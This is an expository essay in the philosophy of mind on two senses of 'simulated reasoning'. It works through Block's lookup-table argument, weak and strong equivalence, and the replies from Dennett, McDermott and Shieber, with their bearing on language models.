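# Imitating reasoning's answers and emulating its organization: two senses of simulated reasoning

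## Two things "simulated reasoning" can mean

Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, is working out a conclusion from what one knows or supposes. Since the 1950s, programmers have written software for tasks that people do by reasoning, such as proving theorems and playing chess, and philosophers and psychologists have argued about whether such software reasons or only simulates reasoning. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the argument because they answer questions in fluent prose and often write out intermediate steps. Much of the argument depends on the word "simulate", which people use in two senses without always distinguishing them.

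A system simulates a reasoner by *behavioral imitation* when it gives the output the reasoner would give for each input, whatever its internal workings. It simulates a reasoner by *organizational emulation* when it reproduces the pattern of cause and effect among the reasoner's internal parts, in any material, such as neurons, silicon or slips of paper.

Two early programs imitated human conversation convincingly using simple mechanisms. Dawson's *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, recounts a 1972 trial in which psychiatrists could not reliably distinguish the conversations of real paranoid patients from those of PARRY, a program that imitated one. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, worked largely by scanning for key words. The philosopher Ned Block's *The Mind as the Software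 of the Brain* explains that "father" ranks above "everybody" on ELIZA's list, so a user who types that her father is afraid of everybody gets a stock question about her father. Some users were hard to convince that no human being was answering, though Weizenbaum had never meant the program to model language understanding.

### Multiplying from a table and multiplying by a rule

Multiplication shows the difference more clearly than conversation does, because nobody disputes the right answers and there are several ways to get them. The table that schoolchildren memorize, from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, has 144 entries. It is a small *lookup table*, a store that lists an output for each input, so that answering only requires finding the matching entry. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that such a table cannot give the answer to 13 × 12, because it has no entry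 for that product. A child who has learned long multiplication can work it out in a few lines: 2 × 13 is 26, 10 × 13 is 130, and together they make 156. The child can use the same method for 387 × 5,206.

The table makes no errors within its range, and in principle one can always extend the range. As Yetman notes, a lookup table can realize any finite function that a cleverer procedure computes. But the table can become very large. If each number may have up to 20 digits, there are 10^20 possibilities for each, and the table needs about 10^40 entries. A machine that read a billion entries a second would take about 3 × 10^23 years to read them all, trillions of times the age of the universe. Long multiplication handles any of those pairs with at most 20 × 20 = 400 single-digit products and the additions that combine them.

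What happens between question and answer also differs. Block describes a machine that multiplies *m* by *n* through repeated addition, using three registers (places that each store one number). It puts *m* in one register, *n* in another and zero in the answer register. Then it checks whether the *n* register has reached zero. If not, it subtracts 1 from that register, adds *m* to the answer register and checks again. If *m* is 13 and *n* is 12, the answer register goes through 13, 26, 39 and so on, and stops at 156 after twelve rounds. Each number depends on the one before, so if someone changed the 65 to 66 after the fifth round, the machine would finish at 157.

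A table offers no such place to intervene, because changing one entry spoils only that answer and leaves the other 143 as they were. A child who believes that 7 times 8 is 54, by contrast, will go wrong in every long multiplication where one number contains a 7 and the other an 8, and each such pair of digits will make the answer too low by 2 times a power of ten.

Long multiplication itself relies on a table. The child does not work out 7 × 8 each time but recalls it from a list of single-digit products, 100 entries if one counts the zeros. Block calls an operation *primitive* when explaining how it works is a matter for electronics or physiology rather than the study of the mind. Two primitive devices count as equivalent if they have the same inputs and outputs, but he says this holds only for primitive devices. Whether a system "looks up" an answer or "works it out" therefore depends on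 the *grain* of the description, which is how finely one describes the system's organization, from input and output alone down to single neurons or, in an artificial network, single weights. The child and the table are the same if one compares only their 144 answers. They differ at the next finer grain, where the child works through steps and the table does not, but the child recalls each single-digit product just as the table looks up its answers.

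So a system can match a reasoner's answers without matching the workings, or the reverse. Suppose a careful accountant multiplies with pencil and paper, and a child follows the same method but gets one single-digit product in a hundred wrong. When the child multiplies two 20-digit numbers, her chance of getting all 400 products right is about 2 percent. A computer program that converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back will be right every time. The child's workings are much closer to the accountant's, even though the program matches the accountant's answers much better. In a related case from Yetman, a driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto with its compass rose turned the wrong way round will reliably get lost while still steering by the map.

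Such cases arise because the child copies the accountant at one level of detail but differs from her at a finer one, where the child's memory is less reliable. A copy that was exact at every level would make the accountant's mistakes at the accountant's rate. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, accordingly takes the organization relevant to the mind to be organization described finely enough to determine what causes behavior. At that level, a copy with the right workings also has the right behavior. At coarser levels, a copy can have either one without the other, and most real comparisons between people and machines are coarse.

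### Weak and strong equivalence

Philosophers and psychologists drew much the same distinction for computer programs when they began to offer programs as theories of the mind. Two programs are *weakly equivalent* when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* when they also produce those outputs in the same way. Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968) is the usual starting point, and Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) discussed his version.

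Authors define "the same way" differently. The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes it to mean that every intermediate state in one program's run has exactly one counterpart in the other's, and that the counterparts occur in the same order. Dawson's definition, which he takes from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, requires the same algorithm and the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations from which the algorithm is built.

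Buller works through an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then returns 126 for the input 6. One rule that fits is

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*,

since the long product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. A longer rule ends with + (2*n* − *n*) in place of + *n*. The two agree on every input there is, and Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about the states in between, because only a machine following the longer rule ever computes 2*n*. Buller has the better of this exchange. If one wants only to predict the next output, either rule will do, but Flanagan had asked how the computer gets its results, and to that question at most one of the rules is the true answer. The example also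 carries a warning about testing. Anyone who had stopped after five inputs would have concluded that the computer simply repeats whatever number it receives, so a run of matching answers does not establish even weak equivalence.

According to the psychologist Christopher Green, Fodor argued that a theory of how people answer questions must do more than match their answers. If mapping inputs onto outputs were enough, one could postulate a "question-answering function" that pairs every question with its answer, which would explain nothing.

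But weakly equivalent programs agree on every answer, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as timing. A well-indexed table takes about as long over 2 × 3 as over 12 × 12, whereas Block's adding machine slows down in proportion to *n* and long multiplication slows down as the numbers gain digits. Errors also provide evidence. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, cites work on children's subtraction in which researchers studied only the wrong answers. Mistakes that might have seemed random turned out to follow from detailed rules the children were applying, some of them faulty. One can also ask people to think aloud as they solve a problem, which can reveal intermediate steps. Pylyshyn cautions that people may rationalize after the fact and often leave steps out, so a step missing from the report may still have taken place.

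None of this is decisive. Buller argues that timing can settle a choice between programs only if each type of state in the program corresponds to a type of state in the brain, and people who explain the mind in terms of programs have often denied this correspondence. Pylyshyn concedes that the available tests can show that a process has hidden steps but can never show that we have found them all.

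Weak equivalence is behavioral imitation that holds for every input. Strong equivalence is close to organizational emulation, but it is a relation between programs, requires them to give the same answers, and either holds or fails. Organizational emulation is a relation between physical systems that can hold at one level of detail and fail at another, and an imperfect emulation may give worse answers than a system organized quite differently.

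### A working definition of reasoning

As a working definition, reasoning is moving from premises to conclusions through intermediate states that affect one another. For example, a traveler might know that the last train leaves at ten and that the walk to the station takes half an hour. She infers that she must leave by half past nine. Since the speeches begin at nine and last an hour, she then infers that she will miss the end of them. The second conclusion depends on the first, so if she learned that the walk takes an hour, she would infer that she must leave by nine and miss the speeches altogether.

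Philosophers dispute nearly every part of this. Those who judge reasoning by its results see no need to mention intermediate states, while others want a stricter account of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a thesis on which reasoning operates on mental symbols and responds only to their form, not their meaning. Chalmers thinks it is a mistake to tie the computational approach to such symbols. In many neural networks, patterns of activity across many units carry the meaning, while single units may mean nothing, and he still counts what these networks do as computation. John Searle, by contrast, objects that form alone is never enough for meaning, and it is hard to see how a process without meaning could have premises.

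Block's adding machine also literally satisfies the definition if we count 13 and 12 as its premises, and some will take that as a reason to want a stricter definition. Because the definition requires intermediate states, it rules out the lookup table from the start. Using it to prove that a table does not reason would therefore be circular, so that conclusion needs a separate argument.

### Where language models come in

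A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called *weights* or parameters. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next in a text, usually one that a person wrote, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Developers then usually train the model further, on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step text that precedes the final answer. The earlier steps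 can affect the later ones because they become part of the model's input.

The data for this training are mostly the output of reasoners, including their arguments, exam answers and occasionally their written working. Training adjusts the model's weights to make such output more likely, without prescribing how the model produces it. Yetman points out that describing a model as combining tokens according to the statistics of its training text describes the task it performs but leaves open which algorithm it uses. A network trained on multiplication problems might end up with something like a table, something like a procedure, or a patchwork of both.

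There are four main views on whether either kind of simulation would amount to reasoning. Some, following Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's, hold that right answers are enough, whatever produces them. Block holds that they are not enough, because a machine with no intelligence of its own could give them just by searching a list of prewritten conversations. Chalmers holds that copied organization is enough, because mental properties depend on the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, which he calls its causal topology, so a system with the same pattern has the same properties. Searle holds that even copied organization is not enough, because a computer running the right program would still be shuffling symbols that mean nothing to it.

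## The view that right answers are not enough: Block's lookup-table machine

Defining reasoning as a passage through intermediate states excludes the lookup table without argument. Ned Block argued for excluding it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that could keep up its side of any typed conversation for an hour just by looking up its replies in a list, and he concluded that it would have no intelligence at all. By intelligence he meant "something like the possession of thought or reason", not the quality that makes one person smarter than another, so his conclusion applies to reasoning as well.

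Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described such a machine before Block, in a 1956 passage that Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Their machine looks up a suitable response to every situation in a "dictionary", and they remarked that it would pass Turing's test without fitting our intuitive idea of thinking. Block turned this remark into a full argument. He began by stating the view he meant to refute in the best form he could.

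### From Turing's test to a definition of intelligence

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether it can pass. But if we define intelligence strictly as passing the test, we cannot say that an intelligent machine failed for an irrelevant reason or that a stupid one passed by luck. Block therefore considers the disposition to pass instead. A glass is brittle even if nobody ever drops it, and a system can likewise be disposed to pass but fail on some occasion.

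The judge was a further problem. A sharp judge might recognize an intelligent machine by its mechanical style and fail it, and a credulous one might take a mindless program for a person, as some of ELIZA's users did. Block thought it silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are, so he removed the judge. He assumed instead that somebody could specify, in purely behavioral terms, what makes a series of replies "sensible". He doubted this was possible but granted it to his opponents. He also required sensible replies to everything the other party might have said, so that the verdict would not depend on anyone's skill at thinking up questions.

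Finally, he replaced dispositions with capacities. A disposition is roughly a set of statements of the form "given this input, the system produces that output". For a capacity, each statement also includes an internal state, as in "given this input and this state, the system produces that output". A woman who has taken a vow of silence is not disposed to answer questions, but she has the capacity to, because she would answer them if she gave up her vow. Block calls the result the *neo-Turing Test conception* of intelligence, which identifies conversational intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

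### Why the usual objections to behaviorism fail here

Behaviorism is the view that having a mental state is just a matter of how one behaves or would behave. Block reviews three objections that philosophers generally regard as fatal to behaviorism about pain, belief and desire. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that how a mental state affects behavior depends on the person's other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone in front of him only if he knows what it is, and perhaps not even then if he doesn't want to owe anyone a favor. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors, the "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and one can also imagine pretenders who show pain but feel none. Finally, a paralyzed person may be in pain but unable to show it.

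Cases of hidden or blocked intelligence do not threaten the neo-Turing Test conception, because a clever person who plays the fool or cannot move still has the capacity to answer sensibly. To show that this capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, a critic needs something that can converse sensibly about anything without being intelligent. The pretenders are the parallel case for pain, since a strong enough wish to seem in pain will produce all the right behavior. But it is hard to see how a being without intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it, because keeping up the pretense would itself take intelligence. Block granted that no combination of mental states seemed able to produce such a pretense in an unintelligent being, but his machine converses sensibly without any mental states.

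### How the machine works

Block starts from all the strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. Their number is finite because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and a typist has a limited speed. A team of programmers keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which the second party makes sense. Almost any reply can be sensible in the right context, including nonsense if the judge asks for it. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a specific person giving them. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to the teletype to answer silly questions. She need not know the latest news, since a person can be intelligent and as out of touch as Robinson Crusoe.

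In a later retelling, Block names the aunt Bubbles and supplies some of her lines. Suppose the judge types "Explain general relativity." The machine collects every string on its tape that begins with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, which might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." The judge then types a row of alternating x's and y's. The machine collects the strings that begin with those three entries, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, "My nephew warned me that you might type some weird messages." If the judge asks what else the nephew said, the machine matches all five entries and prints the sixth, perhaps "He said you would be nicer."

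The machine always finds a matching string because the programmers kept every conversation in which the aunt's replies make sense, even if the other speaker's remarks do not. It only compares each sentence with stored sentences and prints the one that comes next.

Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree. The programmers write down everything the judge could type first and choose one reply to each. Under each reply they write everything the judge could type next, again with one reply to each, and so on until the hour is up. A conversation is then a single path down the tree, and the machine only has to keep track of its position. Conversations that begin the same way share that part of the tree, which saves a great deal of repetition. The tree also removes the random choice, so the same remarks in the same order always get the same replies. The computer scientist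 Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that judges who compared notes could identify the machine this way.

McDermott adds that if the judge asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 ÷ 203, Aunt Bertha ought to take longer over the division. The programmers can arrange this by storing, with each reply, the time at which the machine should print each character. Timing would then no longer reveal the table, and one would have to look inside the machine to detect it.

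Block extends the argument from typed conversation to a robot that takes in the world through eyes and ears. He observes that an intelligent being could have coarse senses, and imagines Martians whose eyes deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like newspaper photographs. The number of possible pictures of a given fineness is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to each sequence, and a robot with such a list would behave as intelligently as a person in every situation. Philosophers often discuss the machine in this form, under the name Blockhead.

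### What follows from it

Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", but the neo-Turing Test conception counts it as intelligent because it can reply sensibly to anything anyone types. The conception must therefore be false. Nobody could build the machine, since the list would be astronomically long, but that does not matter to an argument about what intelligence is. Block also concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it, a thesis he calls *psychologism*. On the full version, one system could be fully intelligent and another not intelligent at all, even if they were exactly alike in everything they do and would do in other circumstances.

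Block concedes that the machine doesn't quite prove this, because its replies are sensible but aren't those of any real person. So he imagines that the programmers use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say at every point. The machine would then give the same reply as she would to every possible remark, but it would match the judge's words against a list, while she would think about them.

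Block tells another story about Martians to show that psychologism is not a prejudice in favor of our own kind of mind. These Martians behave just as humans do. They learn our languages, trade with us and write for our journals. Then psychologists from both planets compare the two species and find that they process information quite differently. For instance, when drawing conclusions from English sentences, one species might apply rules of inference to the English itself. The other might first translate the sentences into an internal language that makes their logical form explicit, which simplifies the rules but adds a translation step.

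Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. Psychologism would have that consequence only if all intelligent behavior had to come from a single kind of processing. Block makes the much weaker claim that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behavior. So his argument doesn't support the idea that a system must emulate the organization of a human reasoner in order to reason, and his Martians reason perfectly well with a different organization.

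### Borrowed intelligence

Block holds that any intelligence in the machine's remarks belongs to its programmers, but he denies that the same is true of every machine, as a critic might object. If engineers ever build an intelligent machine, he expects that they will give it general methods of learning and solving problems. What it then works out will be its own achievement, just as our intelligence is our own even though we owe it largely to our parents. But when his lookup-table machine prints a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation.

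A more serious objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". We ordinarily judge people's intelligence by what they say and do, so a condition about inner workings looks like a new rule. Block replies with a story he had heard was true, about a man he calls Jones who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and continues this way to the end. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other, so Jones, who got the method from a comic book, is certain to score either a win and a loss or two draws.

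Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead us because they merely echo someone else's intelligence. He adds Putnam's point about words for natural kinds. Iron pyrites may look just like gold, but a chemist who denies that it is gold has not given the word "gold" a new meaning.

The chess story supports Block's argument less than he suggests. Jones cannot match a grandmaster on his own, as a game against a single opponent would show. He performs brilliantly without having the capacity to play that well, so a defender of the neo-Turing Test conception can dismiss him as readily as Block can. Block's comparison of the machine with a two-way radio has the same limitation. A radio gives sensible replies when there is a sensible person at the other end, but, as Block says, it has no capacity of its own to make them. For his argument, Block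 needs an example of something that has the whole capacity and is still not intelligent.

Block gives a better argument in a footnote, where he explains that echoing is not in itself what disqualifies the machine. If its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, its replies would echo nobody. He holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort".

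The footnote also protects Block from one of McDermott's arguments. McDermott pictures the people who write the table as actors improvising Aunt Bertha's lines. If an actor answers the judge directly, the judge is plainly talking to the actor. If a crowd of actors stays one remark ahead by recording replies to every possible next remark, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The same is true if they stay two or three remarks ahead, or finish the whole hour in advance. McDermott concludes that a table people have written in this way is only a recording of them and should not count as a contestant. The argument does not apply to a table that arose by accident, which McDermott accepts is conceivable.

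Block also asks what would follow if human beings turned out to process information exactly as his machine does. He is not sure what he would say. If "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in us, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist and remain an atheist. Block thinks he is committed only to the claim that we do not work like the machine, and he thinks the evidence for this from psychology is overwhelming.

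In a different footnote, however, Block maintains that string searching falls below a minimum that anything must meet to count as intelligent. If so, the discovery would seem to show that we had never been intelligent, and his verdict on the machine would not depend on any facts about us.

### The missing account of "richness"

A critic might say that the machine has its own kind of intelligence, "shmintelligence", and ask why ours should be better. Block replies that the machine falls short because it lacks a certain "richness" of processing, not merely because it differs from us. He suggests that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but admits that he cannot say much more. He thinks he does not need to, since one could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive even without a better definition to offer.

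This is a fair reply, because a counterexample needs only a clear verdict, but not everyone agrees about the machine as they do about paper clips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that Blockhead does process information, however inefficiently, and that this, together with its behavior, might be grounds for crediting it with some level of intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005) agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behavior, not its processing, counts against it. But an intelligent person might have typed the same words, so the fault would seem to lie in how the machine produced them, which is close to Block's own position.

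Changing something inside the machine, as one might change a number halfway through a multiplication, suggests what the missing richness might be. If someone alters one reply in the tree, so that Aunt Bertha says "Ask my niece, she's the professor," the replies further down that branch stay the same. When the judge asks what the professor teaches, the machine prints "He teaches physics." If someone persuaded the real Aunt Bertha that her niece was the professor, the change would affect everything else she said on the subject. Her replies come from beliefs that she reuses and that influence one another, whereas the machine stores each reply separately. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson make a similar complaint, which McDermott quotes, that the state behind the machine's early replies "plays the wrong kind of role" in causing the state behind the later ones.

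McDermott thinks this is only a difference of detail. Suppose that a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, beliefs included, and so thinks if any program can. During the test it repeats one cycle: it reads a remark, reacts using what it knows, and updates what it knows. Optimizing software often "unrolls" such a cycle to make a program faster, writing out several rounds in sequence so that the computer checks less often whether to continue. This changes the program's text but not its behavior. McDermott argues that a long enough series of such changes would turn the model of Aunt Bertha into the lookup table. He then asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

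One can resist this argument without naming a decisive step, since a man can go bald without any single hair making the difference. Working out how the model would react to each possible remark is also part of the conversion, because the finished table contains the replies. McDermott calls the conversion mindless, but if the model thinks when it reacts to a remark, that thinking took place during the conversion, and a machine that consults the table afterward does not repeat it. In the case of the cosmic accident, no thinking ever took place, yet the table could have exactly the same entries.

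Still, McDermott has found where Block most needs the account he lacks. Some programs fall between the full model and the bare table, working out some replies and looking up others. If we accept Block's verdict on his machine, sensible conversation is not enough for reasoning, because a system that only looks things up could manage it. But his example does not settle how much a system must work out for itself, or in what way. A child who does long multiplication with memorized products also falls in between. We readily say that she reasons, but Block's argument does not explain why.

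## The view that right answers are enough, and its replies to the lookup table

Those who judge reasoning by its results can easily explain why a child who does long multiplication is reasoning. She will get any multiplication right, apart from the odd slip, and they require nothing more. Several philosophers and computer scientists have taken the same view of thinking in general. Defenders of this view have replied to Block's machine since at least 1978, when the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of the argument at a conference.

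### The case for judging by behavior

People judge one another this way. Nobody examines a colleague's brain before deciding that she can reason. If we learned that her brain worked differently from other people's, we would be surprised, but we would still ask her advice. Michael Dummett extended the point beyond human beings in a passage that Block quotes. He thought that if a Martian learned a human language, or engineers built a robot that behaved as a speaker of the language must, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of how the language works "with as much right as to a human speaker", however different its internal mechanisms.

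Turing worried that his test might be too hard, since a machine might do something that should count as thinking but is very different from what people do. He answered that this need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass. He therefore treated passing as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

Gilbert Ryle had a more radical reason for looking only at behavior. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he held that when we call a performance intelligent, we are describing the performer's "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not the hidden causes of the performance. On his account, to call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to name anything in the glass that makes it break.

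The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the disagreement by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. It makes sense to say that Peter is faking a cough to get out of school, because a cold has a hidden cause, a germ, which may be absent when the cough is present. But after an hour's conversation with Pietro in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that he is faking fluency to win a scholarship. Those who accept Turing's test think that intelligence is like fluency. Dennett, who is one of them, called the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and complained that philosophers had made it a pretext for arguing about "imaginary counterexamples".

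The claim that right answers are enough can be constitutive or evidential. On the *constitutive* claim, reasoning consists in the capacity to behave in certain ways, as fluency consists in the capacity to speak well. On the *evidential* claim, the behavior is only evidence of reasoning, as a cough and a fever are evidence of illness. Block's lookup table, an imaginary machine that nobody could build, may refute the constitutive claim without refuting the evidential one.

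### The size of the table

Block himself raised the objection from size. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word English sentences. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The machine's list would then have (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings.

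The tree version of the machine stores only one reply to each remark, so it branches only when the judge speaks. If the judge makes 50 remarks, the last layer has (10^15)^50 = 10^750 replies, and all the earlier layers together add less than a trillionth of that. The tree is smaller than the list by a factor of 10^750, but it is still far too large to build. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates 10^400 entries for conversations of just 100 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

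Block's figures are also too low, because they leave out nonsensical remarks, such as a row of x's and y's, to which Aunt Bertha must have a reply. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. With 95 characters to choose from, that allows about 10^989 different remarks. He then restricts the judge mainly to the 10,000 commonest words, with a small allowance for names and punctuation, and still counts about 10^367. Over 50 exchanges the tree would need some 10^18,350 replies. (McDermott prints 10^17,500, a slip that does not affect his argument.)

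Block replies that he needs only a machine that is logically possible. Behaviorists offered their account as an analysis of what "intelligent" means, and such an analysis has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, including machines no one could build. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible. Its tapes could then fit inside a human head, and creatures the size of electrons might do the recording. Even if physical law rules this out, he says, the machine is compatible with human psychology, because people just like us could exist in a universe that also contained such creatures. The behaviorist account therefore could not be a law of human psychology either.

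The lookup table is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence by behavior. But Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing never offered a definition. On their reading, he needed only the claim that, in the actual world, machines that do well in his test think, and a table that could not actually exist does not refute that.

### How long a real table could last

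Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that passing can still prove intelligence in a slightly weaker sense, taken from computer science. In an *interactive proof*, one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions, with a small, calculable chance of error.

Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures, and Victoria has no practical way of checking. She secretly picks one at random, scrambles the labels on its points and asks him which network it came from. If the structures differ and Peter can tell them apart, he will always be right. If they are the same, nothing in the scrambled copy shows which one she picked, so he can only guess. A guesser would give 20 right answers in a row about once in a million attempts.

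Conversations can show a general capacity in a similar way. Monkeys at typewriters might by luck type sensible replies in one conversation, but not in many. Suppose a machine has the capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and passes our test only if it does so in more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones. Shieber shows that a machine without the capacity then has a chance of passing smaller than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

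That rules out luck but not a table, which does have the capacity. Shieber uses physics to exclude the table. He allows one bit, the information in a single yes or no, for every cube of space whose sides measure about 10^−35 meters, arguing that storing information on a smaller scale would make the region collapse into a black hole. The accessible universe could then hold at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. English carries about one bit per character, so each further character roughly doubles the number of likely texts. By about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more likely texts than the universe has bits. People speak some 200 words a minute, so a table would fail in less than a minute of speech.

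The estimate barely depends on the physics, because the table's size doubles with each character. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, it could store a table for only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of talk.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the calculation. If a machine can store *N* bits, the longest test it can pass from memory lasts log₂(*N*)/16.7 seconds, where 16.7 is the number of bits per second in ordinary speech. A store as large as the universe gives 36.6 seconds. But the machine could not use an entry so far away that light from it would arrive after the test had ended. Counting only the entries that are close enough lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, which no longer depends on the age of the universe. Work on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not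 its volume, which would lower the limit to 18 seconds. A more realistic store, a mile in radius with a trillion bits in every cubic centimeter, would be enough for a test of 5.6 seconds.

The surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides, so it also counts against Block's electron-sized scribes. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play his game well enough to fool many judges for five minutes. By the formula, a lookup table of that size could play for less than two seconds, so Turing was far from imagining a table.

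All this assumes that the judge may ask anything. Shieber points out that if a judge keeps to a topic he knows the programmers have prepared, the transcript will look just as impressive to a reader but will be no evidence of the machine's general capacity. The same problem can arise without collusion. If most judges ask much the same questions, a machine can answer most of them from a modest store of answers, and only unusual questions will reveal that it is doing so.

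### Dennett's amendment

Dennett proposed adding a resource limit to the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to reply sensibly without an *exponential explosion of search*. In such an explosion, each additional step multiplies the resources required, perhaps by ten. The artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon regarded avoiding these explosions as the task of intelligence.

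Block first replies that Dennett has conceded the argument. The amended definition sets a condition on internal processing, even if a minimal one, so it is a form of psychologism.

He then asks whether the system must avoid an explosion altogether or only postpone it. If postponing is enough, his machine may qualify, since a reduced version of it might last long enough to pass a reasonable test. If the system must avoid an explosion, people may not qualify, since our own methods may succeed only because the tasks we face are short, and may explode on longer ones.

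Block suggests several ways to make the machine smaller. The judge could keep to Basic English, which has only 850 words. The programmers could also imitate an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads questions and complains about the test, and could add some of ELIZA's tricks. But a full table for an hour-long test could fit within 10^120 bits, the capacity that the surface-area limit implies for the whole universe, only if the judge conveyed no more than about 400 bits, the equivalent of 80 words. Tricks that shrank the table enough to allow an hour of free questioning would have to account for most of the machine's ability to answer, and the machine would no longer be the kind of counterexample Block needs.

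Shieber thinks Dennett's condition restricts the wrong resource. Finding the next reply in the tree takes hardly any search, but the storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He therefore requires that a system's storage not grow this way. Block had called Dennett's amendment *ad hoc*, added only to exclude Block's example. Shieber replies that forbidding exponential storage just forbids memorization, which was the original objection to the machine.

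He also restates the condition to compare what a system can do with how much it can store. The system must be able to reply sensibly to whatever one might say in a conversation whose length, in bits, is at least the logarithm of its storage. Suppose a human brain can store 10^15 bits. The logarithm of that to base 2 is about 50, so a person meets the condition if she can cope with anything one might say in 50 characters, or about ten words, even if her methods would eventually explode on some enormous task. This avoids Block's dilemma but does not remove the concession, since a limit on storage is still a condition on what is inside the system. However, Shieber has shown how a judge could learn from outside that a system meets it.

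### Conversations without a time limit

Block's programmers can finish their table only if they know how long the test will last. If the judge may continue indefinitely, no finite table is large enough. Choi makes the same point about arithmetic. There are infinitely many multiplication questions, so a finite book of rules that answers all of them must contain a method.

Block replies that people are finite too. Nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, so a definition that demands unlimited conversation would exclude us. Choi's argument has the same problem, because no judge can type an arbitrarily long number in an hour, and no person could multiply it even if one did.

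A defender might say that death, boredom and distraction only interfere with an unlimited capacity, as Noam Chomsky says of our capacity to understand sentences of any length. Without this interference, a person could go on conversing forever, while the table would still run out. Block agrees. But to say what counts as interference, the defender must distinguish memory, language, motives and emotions as separate parts of the mind, and a behaviorist cannot accept a definition that does this.

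One could set aside only death from natural causes, which requires no theory of the mind. Block replies that people may have no way to erase old memories. Someone who lived long enough would then fill her memory and stop making sense, although she had been intelligent for centuries. Or, if human memory can hold only two hundred years of conversation, programmers might write conversations that started over every thousand years, and a human judge would not notice the repetition.

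These replies defeat the behaviorist definition, but Block concedes a difference between people and his machine that resembles the one between long multiplication and a multiplication table. A child who does long multiplication is working differently from a table, even if nobody ever gives her a number long enough to show it.

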